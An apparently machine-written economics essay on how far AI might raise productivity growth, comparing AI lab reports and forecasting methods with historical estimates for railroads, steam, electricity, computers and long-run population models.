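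The Baumol effect adds a further bottleneck for the whole economy, so the last two columns of the table are too high if AI speeds up only some fields.

### What AI laboratories report about their own research

AI research should be among the easiest kinds of research to automate, since nearly all of it happens on computers. According to company figures in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote 25 percent of new code at Google in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent a few months later. Google also says AI agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

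AI can write most of a researcher's code and still save a much smaller share of their work, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI does three quarters of it with no effort from the researcher. That saves 15 percent of the working day, so the researcher can do about 18 percent more of the same mix of work in the same time.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

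On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he also credited the process with the faster launch schedule, under which the lab released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but did not claim that it runs on its own.

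Both statements could be true. If ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires more and more research effort, and AI may supply part of that effort without lifting progress above its old trend. The October report is still the better evidence because it used an index of what the models can do, whereas a company chooses when to release models and how many versions to offer.

Outsiders have trouble checking such reports. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other AI developers. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that scores on capability tests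 may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, and propose measures that would track this automation directly.

A large speed-up in AI research might also stop early. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and Epoch AI reports that both experimental computing power and the efficiency of AI software have been growing three- to fourfold a year. If researchers and computing power are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, as between labour and capital in American manufacturing, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would improve software less than tenfold before the shortage of chips stopped them. Nobody has a good estimate of that elasticity for AI research.

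### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish three kinds of invention by how long they raise growth. The light bulb made workplaces safer and more productive, but once every workplace had one, growth returned to its old rate. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer. Factories first replaced their steam-driven belts with wires and motors, then rearranged their floors because machines no longer had to stand near the belts. The microscope made research cheaper.

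Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the electric dynamo, and a tool that makes research more efficient, like the microscope. Their evidence comes from patents, company earnings calls, the subjects people ask AI about, and case studies in finance, health care, information and electricity generation. They expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but caution that companies have usually taken a long time to adopt major technologies.

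They also write that inventions like the microscope produce a sustained increase in growth. In a model where ideas get harder to find, that is true only if the instrument keeps improving, because a one-time speed-up in research raises growth only temporarily. Benjamin Jones calculates that after 150 years people would be about 50 times as rich if growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, and about 14 times as rich if it didn't. To sustain the higher rate for that long, AI would have to keep taking over more research tasks or keep getting better at them.

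### Counting AI as a better way to innovate

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) quantify the microscope idea in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, using national accounts instead of lists of tasks. They divide the economy into an upstream part, which produces knowledge such as software, designs, brands and the results of R&D, and a downstream part, which uses that knowledge to make everything else. Much of the upstream work takes place inside ordinary firms.

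AI then raises labour productivity in two ways. The production effect is TFP growth in the upstream part of the economy times that part's share of the economy. The use effect is the growth of knowledge capital per hour worked times the share of income that this capital earns. AI enters as a method of innovation through the use effect, which also covers software that people use to write more software.

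They first apply this to software in American business from 2017 to 2024, when labour productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year. Software industries made up 6.3 percent of the business economy and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year, which gives a production effect of about 0.35 percentage points. Software capital earned 6.9 percent of income, and the amount of it per hour worked grew by nearly 10 percent a year, which gives a use effect of 0.67 points. The two effects add up to 1.0 point, or half of labour productivity growth.

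Bontadini and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is already visible in the statistics. But software also supplied half of labour productivity growth from 2012 to 2017, or 0.4 of 0.8 percentage points. Its contribution in points later rose much more than its share, and that rise could have several causes. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so most of the later period was before generative AI was widely used. Bontadini and colleagues accept that linking the acceleration to AI would require more research.

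Their projection uses a similar sum:

extra labour productivity growth = advantage × (share + share ÷ labour's share of income)

The advantage is the number of percentage points by which AI makes upstream TFP grow faster than TFP elsewhere, and the share is the size of the upstream part. The estimate for the United States uses an advantage of 2.5 points, an upstream share of 15 percent and a labour share of 60 percent. This gives 2.5 × (0.15 + 0.25), or 1 point a year, where the 0.25 reflects the extra investment that cheaper knowledge encourages. The estimate for Europe uses an advantage of 1 point and an upstream share of 10 percent, which gives about 0.3 points a year. Europe has invested less in knowledge than the United States, and TFP in its software industries has grown much more slowly.

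The 2.5 figure comes mainly from software, whose lead over the rest of business in TFP growth widened from 2.1 to 4.7 points between the two periods. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase to generative AI. However, the 15 percent upstream share covers all knowledge production, including marketing and design, where AI may help less. With an upstream share of 5 percent, close to that of software alone, the projected gain falls to 0.33 points. The price of all knowledge assets fell by 2.5 percent a year relative to other business output from 2019 to 2022, which supports the higher number, though some of that fall would have happened without AI.

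Other omissions make the estimate too low. Bontadini and colleagues, like Acemoglu, leave out AI's effects on basic science. They also omit the benefit to firms that learn from others' discoveries without paying, although they note that software companies now guard their knowledge more closely than before. The calculation gives no date by which growth would reach the higher rate.

Some researchers expect AI to add more than earlier technologies did because it improves activities that are already large. Steam engine production accounted for less than 4 percent of GDP until the 1860s, about a hundred years after the technology first appeared, whereas producing and delivering software already accounts for about 4 percent in some countries.

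## Where cost-share estimates misjudged earlier technologies

Economists have measured steam, railroads and computers by their share of the economy, and later researchers have worked out how far those estimates were off and why. Nobody made such an estimate for electric motors in 1900, but historians know enough about the factories of the time to say what it would have missed.

### Railroads

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads. He pointed out that boats on rivers and canals could have served most of the common routes at only moderately higher cost, though many historians had assumed the economy could not have done without railroads. He estimated how much more it would have cost to move the same farm goods by boat and wagon, and called this the "social saving" from railroads.

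*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) breaks Robert Fogel's estimate of the annual loss without railroads into three parts. Shipping goods from Midwestern markets to the East and South would have cost $73 million more. Getting goods from farms to the nearest of those markets would have cost $94 million more, mostly because of longer wagon trips. Farmland more than 40 miles from navigable water might have gone out of use, with a loss of $154 million in rent. The total is $321 million, or 2.7 percent of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP.

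Fogel presented this figure as an upper limit because he assumed that people would ship just as much at the higher cost, when in practice they would have shipped less and so lost less. The figure therefore already allows for freight being hard to replace, which was the main difficulty in the German gas forecast.

Donaldson and Hornbeck checked the figure against land prices, since farmland should have become more valuable if railroads made it cheaper to reach customers. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and scored each county's "market access", which is the total population of all other counties, with less weight on those that cost more to reach. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg 2024), a later paper that uses the same method, counts a town 100 miles away at 88 percent of its population if goods go by rail and 24 percent if they go by wagon.

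Between 1870 and 1890, a county's farmland value rose about 1.1 percent for each 1 percent gain in market access. From this, Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent. The yearly loss would have been 3.4 percent of GNP, or 3.2 percent in the published version. Even losing all farmland would have cost only 5.35 percent of GNP a year.

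Fogel's estimate therefore holds up well for farming, since a very different method gives nearly the same answer. He was further off on new canals, which he thought could have made up 30 percent of the loss on trade within regions. Donaldson and Hornbeck find they would have made up 13 percent of the loss in land value.

### Why distortions break Hulten's theorem

Hornbeck and Rotemberg find a far larger loss because they drop the assumption, made in both earlier estimates, that every business was already the right size. In an efficient economy, a firm grows until one more dollar of inputs adds only a dollar of output. A distortion is anything that stops it sooner, such as being unable to borrow or holding down output to keep prices high.

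Suppose a small town's only cloth mill keeps its output low, so that cloth worth $100 takes only $87 of wool, labour and machinery to make.

1. A railroad reaches the town and saves the mill $100 on the freight it already ships. Hulten's theorem and Fogel's method both count this saving.
2. Cheaper freight lets the mill sell in distant towns, so it makes another $1,000 of cloth with $870 of extra inputs.
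3. In an efficient economy, the extra cloth would have taken $1,000 of inputs, which would have produced $1,000 of something else. Moving them to the mill would have added nothing, and the freight saving would be the whole gain.
4. Here the inputs would have produced only $870 in efficient firms elsewhere. The economy gains another $130, which is more than the freight saving.

The extra gain grows in proportion to the mill's expansion, not with its square, so it matters even when the improvement is small. With distortions, Hulten's theorem is therefore inaccurate even for tiny changes, whereas in the energy examples it was inaccurate only for large ones. Fogel's upper limit fails for the same reason. The more shippers respond to cheaper freight, the more the undersized firms grow, so assuming no response no longer gives the largest possible gain.

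The size of the extra gain also depends on where the inputs come from. If the mill hires workers from another mill that is just as undersized, they would have produced $1,000 of cloth there too, so the country gains nothing. If it hires immigrants, the country gains the full $130 on top of their wages.

### How much larger the loss was

Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured the gaps from the Census of Manufactures, which recorded what factories in each county earned and spent. On average, factories used about 87 cents of inputs to make a dollar's worth of output. Railroads made manufacturing grow in counties where it had been too small. They did not close the gaps, and there is little sign that they made factories technically better.

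Without railroads but with the same population, American national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add this to Fogel's estimate of 2.7 percent, for a total about three times his. Workers would have lost much more than the average, with real wages about a third lower, because the same number of people would have crowded onto the land near water.

The loss is 27 percent if people could have stayed away from America instead of accepting lower wages there. In that case the model's population is 66 percent lower, and the inputs that firms use fall by about two thirds, or 1.11 in logarithms. Firms' total sales were 1.6 times GDP, because firms also sell to one another. Most of the loss then comes from one multiplication:

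0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 = 0.234

The first number is the average gap per dollar of output. The result is a loss of 0.234 in logarithms, or 21 percent. The remaining points come from production moving away from counties where the gaps were unusually large.

The 27 percent is a high estimate. It assumes the country would have had only a third of its actual population, and some of the missing people would have worked productively in Europe, so part of America's loss would not have been a loss to the world. If the population had been only 33 percent lower, roughly as if recent immigrants and their children had never come, the loss would be 14 percent. The gaps are also uncertain, since any cost the census missed shows up as a gap. If only manufacturing was distorted, the estimate falls from 27 to 16.5 percent.

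Even the highest figure equals only about 12 years of productivity growth at the rate of American manufacturing at the time. Fogel was right that the economy would have grown without railroads, but his 2.7 percent understated what they added. Paul David, an economic historian who later wrote about electricity, objected in 1969 that Fogel ignored economies of scale. Hornbeck and Rotemberg treat much of that critique as an early version of their own in an earlier draft, *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (2019).

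Railroad companies' profits would have been an even worse guide to the railroads' economic value than Fogel's method. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that investment in railroads returned 48 percent a year to society and that the companies received only 7 percent of that return.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and popular histories often put steam at the centre of the industrial revolution. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used a cost-share method to estimate how much steam contributed to British labour productivity. He multiplied the growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that engines earned, then added the savings from cheaper steam power.

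One estimate of the savings from steam power in Britain used Fogel's approach. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower around 1910, so the saving was £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

The table gives his results, with the last three columns in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. Stationary engines are those in mills, mines and workshops.

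| Period | Stationary engines' share of income | Added by stationary engines | Added by railways | Total from steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.1% | 0.01 | none yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.4% | 0.02 | none yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 2.2% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the industrial revolution and had its largest effect 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Water power was cheap and early engines were wasteful, so in 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power. To produce the same power, an engine burned 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 with his design and 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Those engines became economic for textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the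 early 1840s.

Cost shares measured steam's contribution well in hindsight, because Crafts used the share from each period, but they would have forecast it badly. Suppose an economist in 1800 had correctly foreseen how fast firms would install engines between 1850 and 1870, about 5.2 percent a year per worker, but had assumed that steam's share of income would stay at 0.1 percent. The predicted contribution from installing engines would have been 0.005 percentage points a year, a twelfth of the 0.06 points that Crafts finds.

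Crafts leaves out indirect effects, such as factories clustering in cities once engines ran more smoothly. He thinks these effects were negligible before 1850, because inventors had first developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, but they may have been substantial later.

Bontadini and colleagues put steam engine production at 4 percent of GDP in the 1860s, but in Crafts's 2003 accounts 4 percent is the output of railways, and stationary engines earned 1.2 percent. Bontadini and colleagues' comparison with software is also uneven, because software is an industry that AI improves, while the steam figure measures the new technology itself. Britain's mines and textile mills are a closer parallel to software. They existed long before most of them used steam, and engines still took decades to spread.

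### Electricity

Electric lighting and motors were well known by 1900 but still rare. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites David's 1990 article, which reports that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century and that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. In that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent.

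A cost-share estimate made in 1900 would have valued electricity by the cost of the power it replaced. If power made up 3 percent of a factory's costs, even free electricity would have cut those costs by only 3 percent. But total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76 percent in the 1920s.

Most of the gain from electrification came from rebuilding the factory. Under the old system, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners saw no reason to scrap usable buildings, so at first they used electric motors to turn separate sections of shaft, each driving a group of machines. In the 1920s more firms built new plants in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, firms could use light, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order of the work. Materials moved faster, and workers could change one section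 without stopping the whole plant.

David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real factory wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. The evidence for electricity is still good, because 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries sped up at once. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

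### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had spent billions on computers, while American productivity growth had slowed since the 1970s.

*Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) argued that nobody should have expected computers to add much to growth. The paper's estimate multiplies the growth in the stock of computers by computers' share of income. The stock had grown by about 28 percent a year, but the income share was only about 0.6 percent, so computers added 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth from 1970 to 1992. Computers made up 2 percent of the U.S. stock of business equipment and buildings in 1993. Counting software and the people who ran the computers roughly doubled the contribution.

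Oliner and Sichel also predicted that rapid purchases of computers would probably not raise output growth much, because computers would remain a small share of capital. They wrote that predicting a substantial rise would require dramatic assumptions about the return on computers.

The rise began about a year later. From the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, output per hour grew by about 2.75 percent a year, nearly double the average of the previous 25 years. Business investment in computers more than quadrupled in real terms. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) repeated their calculation, this time including communication equipment and the productivity gains of the firms that made computers and chips. They concluded that information technology explained about two thirds of the one-percentage-point increase in productivity growth between the first and second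 halves of the decade.

Crafts reproduces their revised figures. The second row of the table is the contribution of information technology divided by its share of income.

| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income earned by information technology | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Yearly growth in this technology per hour worked | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| Points added by using it | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
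| Points added by making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Labour productivity growth, percent a year | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Misjudging the growth of equipment mattered more than misjudging the share. If the share had stayed at 5.3 percent, the faster growth in equipment would still have raised the contribution from use to 0.86 points, most of the way to 1.02. An economist in 1994 could not have predicted from the shares that firms would soon add equipment nearly twice as fast, or that the computer industry would itself become a large source of productivity growth.

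Over a longer period the 1994 argument looks better. The surge faded, although many forecasters had expected it to last, and from 2012 to 2017 American labour productivity grew by only 0.8 percent a year. Jones finds no lasting change in the growth rate after the computer was introduced. Crafts compares steam with computing and suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of computers so soon.

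David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, found computers' small cost share an inadequate answer to Solow's productivity paradox. The small share explains why computers did not help much, but not why TFP growth in the American economy as a whole fell from about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent between 1966 and 1989. David's explanation was that the economy was partway through a change as large as electrification, and that statisticians missed part of what firms were producing.

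As firms adopted computers, they retrained staff and reorganised work. The national accounts record the wages and office space this takes, but not the resulting skills and new methods, so productivity looks lower than it is while firms are making these investments. David cites estimates that owning a personal computer can cost a business ten times its purchase price. Faster machines did not always make tasks faster. Writing a business letter on a computer brought new work on formats, file storage and repairs, which could use up the time saved.

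### Which of these errors apply to AI

All four technologies eventually added more to growth than an early cost-share estimate would have suggested. But historians tend to re-estimate the effects of technologies that turned out to matter, and rarely those of technologies that faded, so these cases do not show how often a low early estimate is right.

Measuring shares too early is a smaller problem for AI than it would have been for steam. Task accounting weights AI by the cost of the work it affects, so Acemoglu starts with 4.6 percent of all work instead of something like steam's 0.1 percent. His forecast also covers ten years, and steam's share changed little in any single decade. The computer case is a better warning. Oliner and Sichel had good weights and a sensible method, but their outlook was out of date within two years because firms began buying equipment much faster. The equivalent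 risk for AI is that firms use it on far more tasks than a list from 2023 implies.

The experiments behind the AI estimates gave people an AI assistant and left the rest of the job unchanged, much as early factory owners used electric motors to turn the old shafts. The experiments cannot measure what a firm would gain by redesigning the work. In the United States, the main gain from electrification came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, so this omission may matter little for a forecast to 2034 but a great deal for one to 2060. Offices should be quicker to reorganise than factories because they do not need new buildings, but firms still have to retrain people and change who is responsible for what.

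Any estimate that starts with a fixed list of tasks leaves out new goods. A list drawn up in 1975 would not have included desktop publishing, which personal computers made possible in the 1980s. Even correctly predicted products might not show up in GDP, because statisticians struggle to value products that did not exist before.

Ignoring distortions is the least discussed of these errors, and there is no reason to think the distortions have gone away. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the gap in American manufacturing at around 0.3 in 1997, which is not small compared with the nineteenth-century gap. If distortions tripled the gain from AI, as they did for railroads in the estimate that holds population fixed, Acemoglu's 0.66 percent over ten years would become about 2 percent. The multiple may be different for AI, because it depends on which firms grow. AI adds more than its cost share if it helps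 a clinic that cannot borrow treat more patients, and less if it mainly helps dominant firms keep their prices above their costs.

The much larger railroad estimate of 27 percent came from new people arriving to work in undersized firms. AI that only sped up existing workers would not have this effect, but AI that did whole jobs would add to the workforce much as immigrants did.

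## Where growth models and long-run extrapolation misjudged growth

Early cost-share estimates of the growth from steam, electricity and computers were mostly too low. Forecasts from growth models and fitted curves have more often been too high, because growth stopped speeding up or a decade of fast growth ended.

### A curve that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years:

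population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left. In ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, every doubling takes equally long, so the total never becomes infinite. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by this formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

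A curve of this shape arises when the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of people. Biologists usually assume that an animal population's growth rate falls as the population grows, because crowded animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his students argued that people can communicate and so work together against nature, and that larger populations do this better.

The table compares the formula with population estimates that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compiled, and with today's total.

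| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | over 8 billion |

The formula stays within 20 percent of all of Kremer's population estimates from 1500 to 1990, and the last three decades of that period were a forecast. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Scientists predicted Friday Nov. 13, 2026 would be ‘Doomsday’*, the historian MacEachern (2026) dates the formula's failure to about 1993, when the population began to fall behind its predictions.

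The exact day was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, remembers it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek argument for limiting population growth before the planet's limits did. The mistake therefore lies less with the paper than with anyone who takes such a curve literally.

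The margin also understated the uncertainty, because it left out the possibility that the best-fitting curve was the wrong one. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026*, finds that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 and an end date around 2100 also fits the past reasonably well.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and then slowed because parents had fewer children as they got richer, not because of famine or crowding. The paper had said that holding the population constant would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. The rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, mostly because people chose smaller families, which the formula could not represent. In 2026 fertility worldwide is probably too low for each generation to replace itself, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026). Even without this decline,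 the curve would have failed before 2026 because births take time, as Scott Alexander points out in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*. He puts the limit at one doubling per generation.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer, who thought the authors had drawn their conclusion in jest, supplied an economic reason for the pattern. He made two assumptions:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast.
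2. Population grows until income falls back to the level at which parents just replace themselves. If land receives a third of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology then feeds about 3 percent more people.

Together they make population growth proportional to population, as in the 1960 formula. Kremer tested this on 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. The same relationship would now imply population growth of more than 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 1 percent.

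Kremer knew that growth had already slowed, so he extended his model. Population can only grow so fast, so once it is large enough, technological improvement outpaces population growth and income per person rises. Above some level of income, parents have fewer children as their pay rises, because they give up more earnings by staying at home and spend more on each child's education. This is a good explanation, but Kremer added it after the event, and the model does not predict when growth would slow.

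Kremer's comparison of regions that rising seas cut off from each other after the ice age is a more independent test. The four regions still inhabited in 1500 ranked as the model predicts, which had only a one in 24 chance of happening if technology did not depend on population. The model's numbers fit less well. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated 0.36. It also needed each extra billion people to raise growth by about 3.4 percentage points, more than six times the effect in the world data.

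Researchers disagree about how far back the pattern goes. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a curve like the 1960 one only from about 1700. Before that, he finds slow exponential growth of about 0.03 percent a year that gradually sped up. Kremer gives a similar rate, 0.037 percent, for the ten thousand years before the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then to 1600. Both find that growth accelerated, but the evidence for the particular kind of acceleration that a forecast of infinity requires comes mainly from three centuries.

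### World output instead of population

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve, with random shocks added, to gross world product. The fit makes an explosion almost certain, with a median date of 2047. Roodman called this implausible and did not treat it as a forecast. He took the fit as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability, since an explosion can turn into a collapse if it uses up natural resources. Roodman (2026) has the same median year and adds that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

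Estimates of world output for early dates rely mostly on the same population data, so they add little independent evidence. Brad De Long built his series, which starts a million years ago, by combining Kremer's population figures with other estimates, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human* (2023). Angus Maddison's figures before 1500 rely heavily on the same population atlas that Kremer used.

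Roodman's model also overestimates recent growth. One of his colleagues calculates in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that it implies growth of about 7 percent in 2020, when the richest economies were growing by about 2 percent. Going from 2 to 24 percent takes about 3.6 doublings of the growth rate, while going from 7 to 24 percent takes only half as many. The remaining time should therefore be more than twice as long as the model implies.

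Semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find, do not have this problem. They are consistent with steady growth since 1880, but they allow growth to accelerate again if output can buy AI workers, as Davidson argues. The population record supports this conditional claim much better than it supports any date for the acceleration. Growth sped up while output increased the number of people coming up with ideas, and stopped speeding up soon after output no longer had that effect.

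### More researchers, the same growth

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) presented one of the first models to explain growth by deliberate research. In its equation for new ideas, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of ideas, which means that φ, the exponent on existing ideas, is 1. In the model, a country that doubles its number of researchers therefore permanently doubles the growth rate of its technology.

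Charles Jones showed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, while productivity growth had not risen at all. Romer's equation makes productivity growth proportional to the number of researchers, so if research had been adding 1.2 percentage points a year in 1950, it should have been adding about 6 by the late 1980s.

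Kremer had discussed a 1992 version of this objection. He thought φ = 1 might survive, because growth had risen over the very long run and something temporary could have hidden the effect after the war. But he ruled out any value above 1. With φ at 4, for example, the doubling of technology since the war would have made technology grow eight times as fast. Thirty more years of data have not strengthened the case for φ = 1, since American productivity grew slowly in the 2010s even though far more people were doing research than in 1990.

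Jones fixed the problem by setting φ below 1, which gives the semi-endogenous model, in which steady growth needs ever more research. He chose that value because research had multiplied while growth stayed flat, so the model's agreement with that fact is no evidence for it. The years since 1995 are a fairer test. The model passed, as research kept increasing without raising growth, but a model in which research hardly matters would have passed too. A long fall in the growth of research effort would be a harder test, since it should slow productivity growth if the model is right.

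Still, the semi-endogenous model accounts for American growth staying near 2 percent for a century and a half while population, research and knowledge all multiplied. Romer's equation and the 1960 formula both fail to predict this.

### The same parameter from two eras

For forecasts about AI, the value of φ matters less than the return to research, r, which is estimated from modern data at about one third. Kremer combined the ancient population record with modern growth, using TFP growth of 2 percent a year and population growth of 1 percent, and found φ = 2/5 and an exponent on people of 6/5. These values imply that r is 1.2 ÷ 0.6, or 2, about six times the modern estimate.

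Much of the gap comes from what counts as research effort. Kremer counts the whole population, which grows slowly, while the modern estimates count only researchers, whose number has grown several times faster. Neither choice is wrong, but they lead to opposite forecasts. Growth explodes if r plus β is above 1, where β is how strongly output responds to everything that output can buy. Suppose AI did all research, people still did most other work, and β were 0.4. The sum would be 0.73 with the modern r, so growth would fade, and 2.4 with Kremer's, so growth would explode.

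The modern value of r, one third, is also hard to reconcile with the past. In Kremer's farming economy, people were the input that grew with output, and β was two thirds if land took a third of income. β + r is then exactly 1, so population would have grown at a constant rate for millennia instead of accelerating. If land took only a tenth, the sum is 1.23 and growth does accelerate. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of land's share, so the modern value may be barely compatible with the record, but nobody can measure land's share in the Bronze Age.

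### Projections at turning points

Forecasts over ten or twenty years have usually failed for a simpler reason. The forecaster extended the old growth rate, and growth changed pace. The table shows the forecasts an economist would have made by extending the American growth rate of the preceding period. The first row uses David's TFP figures, and the other two use labour productivity figures from Aghion and Bunel.

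| Projection from | Rate extended | Projected rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966, to 1989 (TFP) | 1.4% | 38% | 1% |
| 1995, to 2007 (labour productivity) | 1.4% | 18% | 30% |
| 2007, to 2017 (labour productivity) | 2.2% | 24% | 10% |

Economists usually date the first slowdown to 1973, in the middle of the first row's period. The second row shows the opposite error, at the start of the computer boom.

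Professional projections were more careful but still relied on the recent past. In *Projecting Productivity Growth* (2002), Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh projected that American labour productivity would grow by 2.21 percent a year over the next decade, just below the 2.36 percent of 1995 to 2000. They gave a range of 1.33 to 2.92 percent, depending mainly on how fast computer technology kept improving. For several years their projection looked right, or even too low. Growth slowed after about 2004 and averaged 1.0 percent from 2008 to 2017, below the bottom of their range, although only the first part of that period falls within the decade they projected.

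Research-based growth models did not help predict these turns in productivity growth. For research alone to halve productivity growth within a few years, research effort would have to fall by about half, but it kept rising through both slowdowns. These models describe average growth over several decades and leave out whatever starts and ends a surge.

### Forecasting by parallel with electricity and computers

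Aghion and Bunel use a method that does try to capture a surge. Besides their task-accounting estimate, they assume that AI will raise growth as much as an earlier technology did. Labour productivity growth in percent a year was:

| Wave | Before | During | After | During minus before | During minus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8 (1899–1913) | 3.1 (1921–1932) | 1.4 (1933–1938) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
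| Computers in the United States | 1.4 (1984–1995) | 2.2 (1996–2007) | 1.0 (2008–2017) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

They forecast that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade from 2024 (fifth column). In France, that would raise potential productivity growth from their estimate of 0.5 percent to between 1.3 and 1.8 percent. They expect the gain to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, apart from any lasting effect on research.

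The method is appealing because it needs no list of tasks: a rise in national productivity already includes redesigned factories, new products and everything else that experiments on single tasks miss. But the forecast depends on which technologies the forecaster picks, and these two were successes. Steam added almost nothing to British growth in its first 60 years, and only about 0.4 percentage points a year at its peak. Europe also bought computers but had no surge like the American one.

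The calculation also attributes the entire change in growth to the technology. Oliner and Sichel estimate that information technology accounted for about two thirds of the late-1990s acceleration, which would reduce the 0.8 estimate to about 0.5. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 because of the First World War, but much of Europe was still rebuilding after 1920, which raised growth regardless of electric motors.

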